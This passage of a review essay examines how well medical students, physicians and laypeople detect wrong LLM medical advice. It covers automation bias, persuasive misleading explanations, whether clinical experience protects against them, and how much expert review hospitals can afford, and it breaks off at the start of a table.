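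That 20% is not directly comparable with the 55% and 56% from the medical studies. The business students had to assess the answer's content instead of choosing between "correct" and "incorrect", so guessing would have helped them much less. They also saw only one answer, from GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and an easier or harder question might have given a very different rate. But the study weakens the explanation that participants in the medical studies did poorly because they had no time or sources. Business students with strong marks, good writing and a sceptical attitude to AI were more likely to find the error, while skill at applying learned methods helped less.

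Engineering students did far better in Deutsch and Oca (2026), *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. In an online survey, 38 volunteers at Duke University judged four solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. Thirty-six students rejected the wrong solution in mechanics, and 34 rejected the wrong one in electromagnetism. They were less sure about the right solutions, and 12 rejected one of these. Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect hallucinations, which seems harsh given that these students caught 92% of the wrong solutions.

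These students were well placed to judge the solutions because the mechanics questions came from a test of the most basic concepts in Newtonian physics, and everyone in the survey had taken or was taking a relevant course. The study included only two wrong solutions, so it provides little evidence about other errors. Students who used AI more often were somewhat less accurate in judging the solutions, so the Chinese trainees who used AI often may have been stricter without being more accurate.

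The table compares the four groups asked to judge a model's answers. The percentages for the students at Imperial and Duke are averages across questions.

| Study | Participants | Model | Share of answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Integrating AI into clinical education* | 137 GP trainees | ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 26% | 86% |
| Waldock and colleagues | 148 final-year medical students | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 71% | 57% |
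| Dang and Nguyen | 211 business students | GPT-3.5 | The only answer was wrong | 20% | Not tested |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | GPT-5.1 | 50% | 92% | 79% |

Students' accounts of how they spot errors help explain why they miss some. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), nearly half of the comments on this question mention answers that seem illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, and almost a fifth mention answers that are too long, too general or off the point. One student's sign of a hallucination was "when it talks nonsense". A plausible error doesn't read like nonsense, and readers will find an answer unexpected only if they already have some idea of what it should be. The engineers had a rough idea of the answer to a basic physics question, but a trainee reading about a complicated patient often has no such idea.

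### When the wrong answer comes with an argument

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested whether students can resist a wrong explanation while answering a question themselves. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam to 111 medical students who had finished their foundation courses but had not begun their main hospital placements. They randomly assigned 37 students to see no explanation, 37 to see correct AI-generated explanations and 37 to see misleading ones.

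Solan (2026), reporting on the trial for the news site *AACE Endocrine AI*, writes that all the explanations had a similar length and format. The misleading ones often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion, as in the earlier example of the swollen calf after a hip operation. A student could have confirmed several of the facts and still reached the wrong diagnosis.

Students given no explanation got 21% of the questions right, those given correct explanations 23% and those given misleading explanations 9%. Misleading explanations cut the odds of a right answer to about 0.36 times the odds with no explanation, while correct ones made no significant difference.

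The control group scored only 21%. Guessing would have scored 20% if the questions had five options, as licensing questions commonly do. These students apparently knew too little to answer most of the questions, so they had little knowledge with which to resist a bad argument. The trial therefore tested people working well beyond their competence. Students do use chatbots in that situation, but the trial doesn't show how easily a student would give up an answer she had good reason to believe.

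A score of 9% is well below guessing, which means the explanations led students to particular wrong options. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers were the exact option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the control group. That option made up about 64% of all answers in the misleading group and 20% in the control group.

Some explanations misled students much more often than others. On highly persuasive items, 82% of the students chose the targeted wrong answer, compared with 18% of controls. On less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%. By the control-group method described earlier, the acceptance rate was 78% for the persuasive explanations (an increase of 64 out of a possible 82 percentage points) and 25% for the weaker ones (19 out of a possible 77). If the researchers grouped the items by how many students fell for them, the grouping itself created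 part of this difference, and the 82% applies to the worst items rather than a typical one.

The correct explanations helped surprisingly little. Students followed misleading explanations to their conclusions nearly two-thirds of the time, and if they had followed correct ones about as often, they would have scored far above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations discussed the medicine without pointing as clearly to one option. Until someone explains this result, the finding that misleading explanations steer novices is more reliable than the broader claim by Teng and colleagues that the harm from AI falsehoods outweighs the benefit of correct guidance.

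Explanations also made the students more confident, even in wrong answers. They rated their confidence on a three-point scale, averaging 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones.

Confidence is "calibrated" when people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. The students who saw correct explanations still showed this pattern, but those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Calibration matters because doubt often prompts a junior doctor to ask for help. If her confidence is calibrated and she sends the ten diagnoses she is least sure of to a senior colleague, those ten will contain more than their share of mistakes. Without calibration, they will be no more useful to check than ten picked at random, and she will be as confident in the mistakes she keeps as in her correct diagnoses.

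The evidence for this loss of calibration is weaker than the evidence for the drop in accuracy. The misleading group gave only about 83 right answers in total, so there was little data to compare. To answer correctly, a student in this group also had to reject the explanation she was given, so it is not surprising that she didn't feel especially confident in her answer.

Solan notes that the researchers acknowledge two limitations. Their explanations were either fully right or fully wrong, which may exaggerate the effect of real AI output, and they tested only junior students from one geographic area. Experience may change the result, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when an LLM gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale.

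An experiment with a more realistic error rate had a similar but less dramatic result. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital make a total of 3,855 prescribing decisions and paid them for accuracy. GPT-4o's advice was wrong in 27% of cases. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five treatments, saw the advice and could then revise their estimates.

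These students had averaged 62% on a preliminary test, so relying on a model that was right 73% of the time made sense for many of them, but they relied on it somewhat too much. When wrong advice came with an explanation, they revised their estimates as if the model were right 79% of the time. Their accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower when wrong advice came with an explanation than when it came alone. Teng's misleading explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points, but that was compared with no AI input.

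### Laypeople reading medical advice

Patients usually have even less basis for judging an answer than junior students do. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) took 150 questions and the doctors' replies from an online health service, and had an LLM answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the LLM's answers for accuracy and placed 44% in a low-accuracy category, meaning that most of the four rated the answer only "maybe" accurate or worse. Across three experiments, the researchers showed 300 online participants a mixture of doctors' replies, accurate LLM answers and low-accuracy ones.

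In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply. They were right about half the time, and their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. This shows they could not recognise an AI's style, a different skill from recognising bad advice.

The second experiment, in which participants rated replies without knowing the source, is more relevant. Participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies, and tended strongly to follow the advice. The three kinds of reply did not differ significantly in length, tone or reading difficulty, so participants had few clues from the wording. For example, when one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the LLM said it might, which sounds reasonable to someone who doesn't know where the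 air comes from. The doctor said it would not, because such air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drain.

Shekar and colleagues asked participants to rate answers instead of judging them right or wrong, so their results do not show what share of errors people caught. But their experiment is closer to everyday life than the student tests in one way, because patients read a chatbot's answer to get help, not to look for mistakes.

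### Whether people check at all

Participants in an experiment have to consider each answer, but in everyday work people can skip the check. *The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 373 medical students, doctors and faculty members in Pakistan. About 59% said they usually did not verify AI output before using it, 32% said they verified selected parts, and only five (1.3%) said they verified nearly everything.

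Students were the least likely to check; 74% usually did not, compared with 65% of house officers (doctors in their first hospital jobs), 57% of faculty, 56% of physicians and 46% of residents. Awareness that AI can fabricate scientific information did not rise with seniority either. About half of the physicians and house officers had never heard of this, compared with 41% of the students and 28% of the residents.

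In the same survey, 36% of respondents said they would assume that convincing references in AI-written text were genuine. If they found that one reference was fabricated, 54% said they would remove it and keep using the rest, and only 27% said they would verify everything that remained.

These findings all concern academic and research work. A doctor who doesn't check a reference for a journal article may well check a child's antibiotic dose. The researchers recruited through WhatsApp and other social networks, and 97% of respondents had taken part in research, so the respondents were not typical of the profession. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Although 59% said they usually did not verify AI output, 86% said they had found false output by verifying it and had changed how they used AI as a result. Respondents may remember one such discovery and still skip the check on most days.

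Health students in Saudi Arabia seem more careful. In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, 75% acknowledged that LLMs can be wrong and 72% said they would not trust them blindly. But these answers describe attitudes, whereas the Pakistani survey asked about habits. Knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes does not necessarily change how students use its advice. The same paper cites a randomised trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), in which a standard warning made no meaningful difference to students' diagnoses.

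### From the test to the clinic

Most tests of error-spotting told people to judge whether an answer was right. A resident who opens a draft discharge plan at the end of a shift mainly wants to discharge the patient, and nobody has told her that half the plans contain a mistake. She would probably catch fewer errors than in an experiment.

On the other hand, she can open a drug reference, call the pharmacist or go back and examine the patient, while the Chinese trainees could do none of this. Sources help most when she consults them routinely, for example by checking every dose against the patient's kidney function. They are much less useful if she consults them only when an answer seems odd, because a plausible error does not seem odd. Even with sources and a reason to use them, 80% of the business students missed the error.

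The biggest difference is how often the model is wrong. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of the questions on Japan's national medical exam. Models may well do worse in clinical work, which is messier than an exam, but no hospital would tolerate an error rate anywhere near 50%.

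Suppose 40 answers in 1,000 are wrong. Reviewers who performed like the Chinese trainees would catch about 10 of them and reject about 134 right answers, so only one rejection in 14 would be justified. Reviewers who performed like the Imperial students would catch about 28 but also reject more than 400 right answers, too many for a busy clinic to tolerate for long.

A reviewer who keeps finding the model right has less reason to object, unless a missed error would do great harm, so reviewers would presumably object less often. But if they trust the model more without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they will miss more of the rare errors, and the catch rates measured in these experiments may then be too optimistic.

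The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. ChatGPT-4o erred mainly on questions that required applying knowledge or evaluating a situation, and it did poorly on the clinical cases, where the trainees had the most trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. If newer models fail mainly on difficult cases, novices will see fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be on subjects they know little about.

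Students in a hospital also don't usually work alone. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) notes that the students in Teng's trial were unsupervised and taking an artificial test. It contrasts the trial with a survey of 372 senior students who used AI tools under experienced clinicians during a year of hospital placements. Students who used the tools more went on to report better AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Those scores were self-reported and do not show that the students caught more errors.

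A randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, provides better evidence that students can improve on a model. Students who used an LLM diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both students without one and the LLM alone. They must have rejected some of its wrong suggestions or got better ones from it than it produced unaided. These students used the LLM while working on a diagnosis, whereas students in most of the other experiments were given a finished answer to accept or reject.

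## Whether clinical experience protects against wrong advice

The students in Teng's trial, who mostly followed persuasive wrong explanations, may not have known enough to resist them. Qualified doctors know more, and professional rules depend on that knowledge. In the most direct comparison, doctors' accuracy held steady when an AI was wrong, while laypeople's fell sharply. Other experiments have found large drops in accuracy among doctors, including specialists with many years of practice. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty and the studies did not all use the same baseline to measure the effect of wrong advice.

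### Laypeople, students and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly compared laypeople and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a new title. They recruited 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, and later added 320 medical students. Each person diagnosed 12 photographs of skin and had an AI's suggestion for each one.

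An image-recognition model suggested answers to the participants. Laypeople only had to decide whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the model was right on 10 of their 12 images. Physicians and students had to name the disease themselves, and the model was right about 79% of the time. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar photographs, or plain-language reasons from GPT-4V, an LLM that accepts images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked for a justification, so whenever the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V produced reasons for a wrong answer.

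GPT-4V rarely invented a sign of disease. More often it relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present. For example, when the image model misclassified a harmless but unusual mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mole's mismatched halves, which are a real warning sign of melanoma but also appear in many harmless moles.

With AI help, the laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The LLM's explanations had the largest effect, raising accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. For people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong. Laypeople gained overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If they had responded the same way to LLM explanations from a less accurate model, they would have done better without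 its help once its accuracy fell below about 61%.

The physicians' accuracy rose by 21.5 points on average but hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever kind of explanation they saw. The gain when the AI was right must therefore have been about 27 points.

The physicians had little accuracy to lose, so this result may overstate how well experience protected them. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. Only about half of them gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and each physician saw two or three wrong suggestions. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the others, bad advice could have overturned only about 22 right answers in the whole experiment. Accuracy also misses some of the harm, because a doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. Xu and colleagues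 give examples of physicians doing this.

The students make a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues classed people as "deferential" if they got at least some answers right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). The difference is probably real, but it could be tiny. The measure also counts some ignorance as deference. A student who ignores the AI still counts as deferential if she gets the two or three hardest cases wrong because she does not know the diseases.

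About half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Among physicians who read LLM explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in the physicians' resilience. But the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, so 19 points is about four people. Among laypeople the average increase was 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. After everyone reconsidered their answers, accuracy was about the same in both orders. In the published abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, the researchers write only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees.

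### How an expert might see through a bad explanation

Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while for someone less experienced "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind before seeing the AI's suggestion.

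The laypeople had just read a tutorial that listed asymmetry as a warning sign, so GPT-4V's remark about the mismatched mole seemed to confirm what they had learned. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of harmless asymmetric moles would give that remark much less weight.

This account is plausible, but the experiment recorded people's diagnoses, not how they used the explanations. It also fits the physicians' results only loosely. Their own first choice was wrong nearly nine times out of ten, so most of them can't have relied on already knowing the right diagnosis when they rejected a wrong suggestion. Perhaps they could tell that the suggested disease did not fit without knowing which one did.

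Alternatively, the physicians may have been slow to accept any suggestion. Even when the AI was right, their first-choice diagnosis was right less than 40% of the time, by the same calculation that gives the 27-point gain. Someone who is good at testing explanations should accept most of the sound ones. But the physicians could list three diagnoses, and with AI help the right one was on the list about 60% of the time, so many of them evidently took the AI's suggestion seriously without ranking it first.

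The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the answer alone and by 17.7 points when the LLM also gave its reasons. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that experts benefit from having reasons to test. The reasons did seem to help the physicians judge their own certainty. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08), but with LLM explanations the correlation was 0.49. When the AI was wrong, their confidence also remained a better guide to accuracy with LLM explanations than with the other displays. For laypeople, wrong LLM explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy, much as misleading explanations seem to have done for Teng's students.

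### Doctors with AI training and planted errors

A 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI* seems to contradict Xu's. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers gave six fictitious cases to 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians given the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment.

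Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group did so. If flawed suggestions hurt only the people who read them, those readers lost about 20 points on average. The course clearly did not fully protect the physicians, but since everyone had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with sound advice, while Xu and colleagues compared people's answers with and without AI. Sound advice usually improves a doctor's answers, so some of the 14-point gap may be help that the flawed group never received. The gap between right and wrong advice was even larger for the physicians in Xu's study, whose accuracy rose by about 27 points with AI help when the AI was right and hardly at all when it was wrong. Both results could occur if good advice helps doctors and bad advice has no effect. Qazi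 and colleagues would have needed a third group, working without advice, to find out whether flawed advice was worse than none.

An older experiment on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, provides stronger evidence of harm to specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms in 2023 on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested grades they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

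| Readers | Graded correctly with a right suggestion | Graded correctly with a wrong suggestion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience made a difference only when they were wrong. The very experienced readers then got more than twice as many mammograms right as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half wrong. This comparison also lacks a group that read without suggestions, but radiologists would be very unlikely to misgrade 80% of mammograms on their own, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly did harm.

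Xu's physicians may have looked resilient partly because their task was so hard, and the contrast with the radiologists supports that suspicion. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, and their accuracy had plenty of room to fall. However, they saw only a suggested grade, with no reasons to examine, and had just seen the system get ten cases right in a row. A chatbot's argument gives a doctor more to check, but it may also be more persuasive, as citations were for some of the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

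Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, likewise found no clear protection from clinical experience.

### Good advice that doctors leave unused

A doctor who ignores a chatbot can't be misled by it but also misses its useful suggestions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied how 101 fully qualified American generalists used advice from a strong model. The cases came from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a question about a patient. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked.

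Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. An automated grader compared each plan with these ratings. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and avoided the inappropriate ones, and errors with more serious possible consequences counted more.

Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. When they used the assistant, they averaged fewer than two exchanges per conversation. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out. The physicians also thought of appropriate ones that GPT-5.4 had not suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4.

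Leaving good advice unused is nearly the opposite of automation bias. But some of the advice may only appear unused because the physicians wrote brief answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader often counted an action as missing if a plan implied it without stating it, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy physician may not think of as part of the answer. Adding every suggestion would have worked well because this model's suggestions were mostly good. Since the researchers planted no errors, the result does not show that the physicians would have caught a dangerous suggestion.

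When Wu and colleagues used the benchmark to test 20 LLMs and four medical search tools without physicians, the systems' advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so, as with clinical notes, a reviewer who only removes wrong statements will leave most of the severe errors uncorrected. The physicians did supply some of the missing actions. They were experienced, but most were not experts in the task, because the questions were ones that generalists send to specialists.

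Less experienced doctors often gain more from AI. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a Pakistani trial that randomly assigned 58 physicians to work through six short written cases with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it, and less experienced physicians benefited most. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a trial with a similar pattern. AI assistance raised accuracy from 43.8% to 53.9% among doctors who were not skin specialists, and from 30.7% to 54.7% among trainees from outside dermatology.

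These gains are weak evidence of who can check an AI, because people who simply copy a good model also improve, and those who knew least at the start improve most. In Xu's study, the deferential laypeople began with lower accuracy than the others (65.8% against 72.5%) and gained more from the AI. The people who benefit most from good advice may therefore also lose the most accuracy when the advice is wrong.

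In the Pakistani trial, the LLM alone scored higher overall than physicians using it, but the physicians using it did better in about a third of cases. *Managed Healthcare Executive* takes this as a sign that human judgement often beats knowledge alone. Some physicians probably improved on the model's answers, but scores vary from case to case, so assisted physicians would sometimes score higher even if they added nothing useful on average.

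American physicians in an earlier trial made much less use of an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which researchers gave vignettes to 26 attending physicians and 24 residents in 2024. The median score was 76% with an LLM and 74% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The Americans had less room to improve than the Pakistani physicians, but they also didn't use most of the help available to them.

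Within a specialty, seniority does not clearly predict who benefits from AI assistance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), adding explanations to an AI's predictions made dermatologists more accurate, but the improvement was unrelated to how expert they considered themselves (correlation −0.08, 61 dermatologists). *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in benefit between mid-level and senior doctors, but there were only 42 of them, and the researchers warn against concluding that both groups benefited equally.

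Doctors in ordinary practice may also be less easily led than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the similarity does not show whether they weighed the assessments carefully or mostly ignored them.

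### What doctors corrected in discharge papers

Outside an experiment, a doctor usually checks a draft about a patient she has treated herself. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports on a trial in a children's emergency department, where researchers randomly assigned children to get discharge documents either made from standard templates or drafted by an LLM and then reviewed by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 of the 153 children, including 58 with LLM drafts.

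Clinicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. The drafts contained 22 statements that the medical record did not support, and the clinicians removed 18 of them. The drafts also contained 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations, and the clinicians caught only six. The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between catch rates of 82% and 27%.

Lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation too. Emergency doctors use the abbreviations in their own notes every day and presumably know what most of them stand for. If a doctor writes "MS" for morphine sulphate and the LLM expands it to "magnesium sulphate", another real drug with the same initials, the sentence still reads well, and she may see what she meant to write. An invented finding is easier to notice because she remembers the child and knows she never examined the ears.

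If this is right, having seen the patient protects against some errors better than seniority does. It also complicates the earlier idea that anyone willing to take the time can catch a false statement by comparing a note with its source. The clinicians could have checked the record, but they had no reason to, because the error was only a small change to a familiar phrase.

Despite the missed errors, none of the 117 final records in this trial contained a discrepancy that the reviewers rated as seriously consequential. However, the trial took place in a single hospital, and the reported results do not separate junior from senior clinicians. Yesil points out that a hospital seeing changes in 83% of drafts might conclude that its doctors were reading carefully, even though they had missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong abbreviations.

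### Whether experts are a sound yardstick

Nearly every result so far relies on experts to judge which answers are right, but experts may approve an answer for the wrong reasons.

Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, asked five hospital physicians in Israel to rate answers to real clinical dilemmas from their own work. In the first stage, each physician put five dilemmas to three AI systems and rated the answers, knowing which system had produced each one. In the second stage, the physicians submitted new dilemmas and received four answers to each in the same format, three from the AI systems and one from a human researcher, without knowing which was which.

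The physicians' median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages, so knowing that a machine had written an answer made no clear difference. They rated the human researchers' answers slightly higher for reliability, clarity and new information. But their satisfaction with an answer was unrelated to whether its citations were accurate and relevant.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were medically correct, so the physicians may have been right to like some answers with bad citations. With only five physicians, the study could also have missed modest differences between the stages. Even so, the study gives good reason to distrust research that judges the quality of an LLM's advice by doctors' satisfaction.

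Experts also disagree with one another, and how much depends on the question. In Xu's study, three dermatologists rated how correct and how informative each AI explanation was. Their agreement was only fair to moderate, with a kappa of 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

Wu and colleagues found much better agreement. Three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9 by how far its benefits outweighed its harms. For 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or clearly inappropriate actions, the three ratings fell within two points of each other. This measure tends to give higher figures than kappa, and it leaves out the uncertain actions, where experts would probably disagree most. But the question was also easier to answer, because specialists who disagree about whether an explanation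 is sound may still agree that the patient needs a scan.

Each case came with a real specialist's answer, but reviewing specialists from different institutions revised the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases. Most changes were small, such as adding a test or an acceptable alternative. One specialist's answer is therefore a reasonable but incomplete guide to what to do, and a study that relies on a single expert may count a good suggestion as a mistake.

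Experts can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists tried to pick out an AI-generated picture of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin, from among three real photographs. Residents succeeded more often than senior dermatologists. Once the researchers revealed the answer, the senior dermatologists could point to specific biological inconsistencies, while the residents had relied mainly on intuition. The study used only one fake image, so the result may be a fluke, and recognising a fake picture is different from recognising bad advice. Still, as with the missed abbreviations, doctors overlooked something they probably knew enough to see.

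### The experience that helped

Long practice in the exact task gave the clearest protection, as with the mammograms. A study by Anriot and colleagues, reported in The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, helps explain why. It compared doctors' diagnoses of skin lesions with those of a foundation model, a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. The model was more accurate than doctors with less than three years of experience, about as accurate as those with three to ten years, and less accurate than those with more than ten.

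When a reader in her first three years disagrees with the model and one of them is right, it is more often the model, so her accuracy will fall if she overrules it every time. In the same situation, a reader with more than ten years of experience is right more often than the model, so her objections are worth acting on. A junior reader's disagreement can still be a useful warning, but someone more senior has to decide what to do about it. As models improve, doctors will probably need more experience to overrule them safely.

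General seniority made less difference. Among the physicians and students in Xu's study, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential, about the same as the difference between physicians and students. In the detailed results, deference did not fall steadily with years of experience, although Columbia DBMI writes that resilience "scaled directly" with clinical experience. People with 10 to 20 years of experience were about 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. People with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely, a difference that could easily be chance. There were probably few of them, since the physicians averaged six years in practice.

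A habit of questioning one's first answer may matter as much as clinical experience. The same participants answered three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. One asks how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if ten printers print ten pages in ten seconds (the answer is ten seconds). Each correct answer was associated with a 4.4-percentage-point lower chance of being deferential. Someone who solved all three puzzles was about 13 points less likely to be deferential than someone who solved none, roughly twice the difference between physicians and students. This is only a correlation, and people who are good at puzzles may also be better at diagnosis.

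How much experience helps also depends on the type of error. A specialist's knowledge probably helps most in catching wrong conclusions and missing steps in a plan. The person who examined the patient, even a resident, may be the best reviewer for catching statements that were never true of that patient. Neither specialist knowledge nor having examined the patient helps much when the reader skims past a wrong abbreviation.

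A hospital that wants experienced reviewers would therefore need to match each reviewer's experience to the task. That is harder to arrange than letting any licensed doctor sign off, and far fewer people would qualify.

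## Whether experts have time to review routine use

Even if a hospital can identify the right expert to check each task, that expert also needs time to do it. Doctors in 2026 use LLMs for so many everyday jobs that independently checking every output would require dedicated staff, and some checks take as long as doing the job by hand. The most promising approach so far is for a model to gather the information and a physician to review the case later. In Google's test of this approach, however, the reviewing physicians rarely improved the diagnosis.

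### How much there is to check

In a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, more than half of US physicians said they use AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The headline figure of 81% adds doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. Thirty per cent used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and the share using it to draft replies to patients rose from 9% to 19%.

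Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI service that clinicians use to look up medical information. OpenEvidence had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, the 950,000 US clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries, about half of them related to clinical decisions.

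If a second clinician had spent two minutes checking each answer, the work would have taken nine million hours, or less than ten hours for each clinician in the study over two and a half years. Most of them could presumably find time to check their own answers. But according to the researchers, they often ask about areas outside their specialty. A kidney specialist who asks about a skin infection can spend ten minutes on the reply and still not know enough to judge it. An expert check would mean finding another specialist while the patient waits.

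### A worked example

Suppose the LLM tools at a large hospital group produce 10,000 outputs a day, and an expert spends two minutes reviewing each. These numbers are invented but plausible. Reviewing every output would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. If 5% of the outputs are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they stop 300 errors a day and miss 200.

The group could instead have its experts check a random tenth, which would take about four shifts. They would see about 50 errors and catch 30, and the other 470 would go through. Such a sample is useful for auditing the system but not for protecting individual patients. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls it impractical for physicians to review every AI-generated image in nuclear medicine.

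The example so far leaves out false alarms. The reviewer from the earlier explanation of d′ rejects 60% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones. If all the reviewers performed like her, they would reject 300 wrong outputs and 4,275 right ones, so only about 7% of their rejections would be justified. Someone would then have to deal with all 4,575 rejections. At five minutes each, this would take another 381 hours, more than the review itself took. A hospital would soon tell its reviewers to reject fewer outputs, and they would let more errors through.

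A better model changes these sums a great deal. The table keeps the same reviewers and the same 333 hours a day.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors a day | Caught | Missed | Review hours per error caught | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
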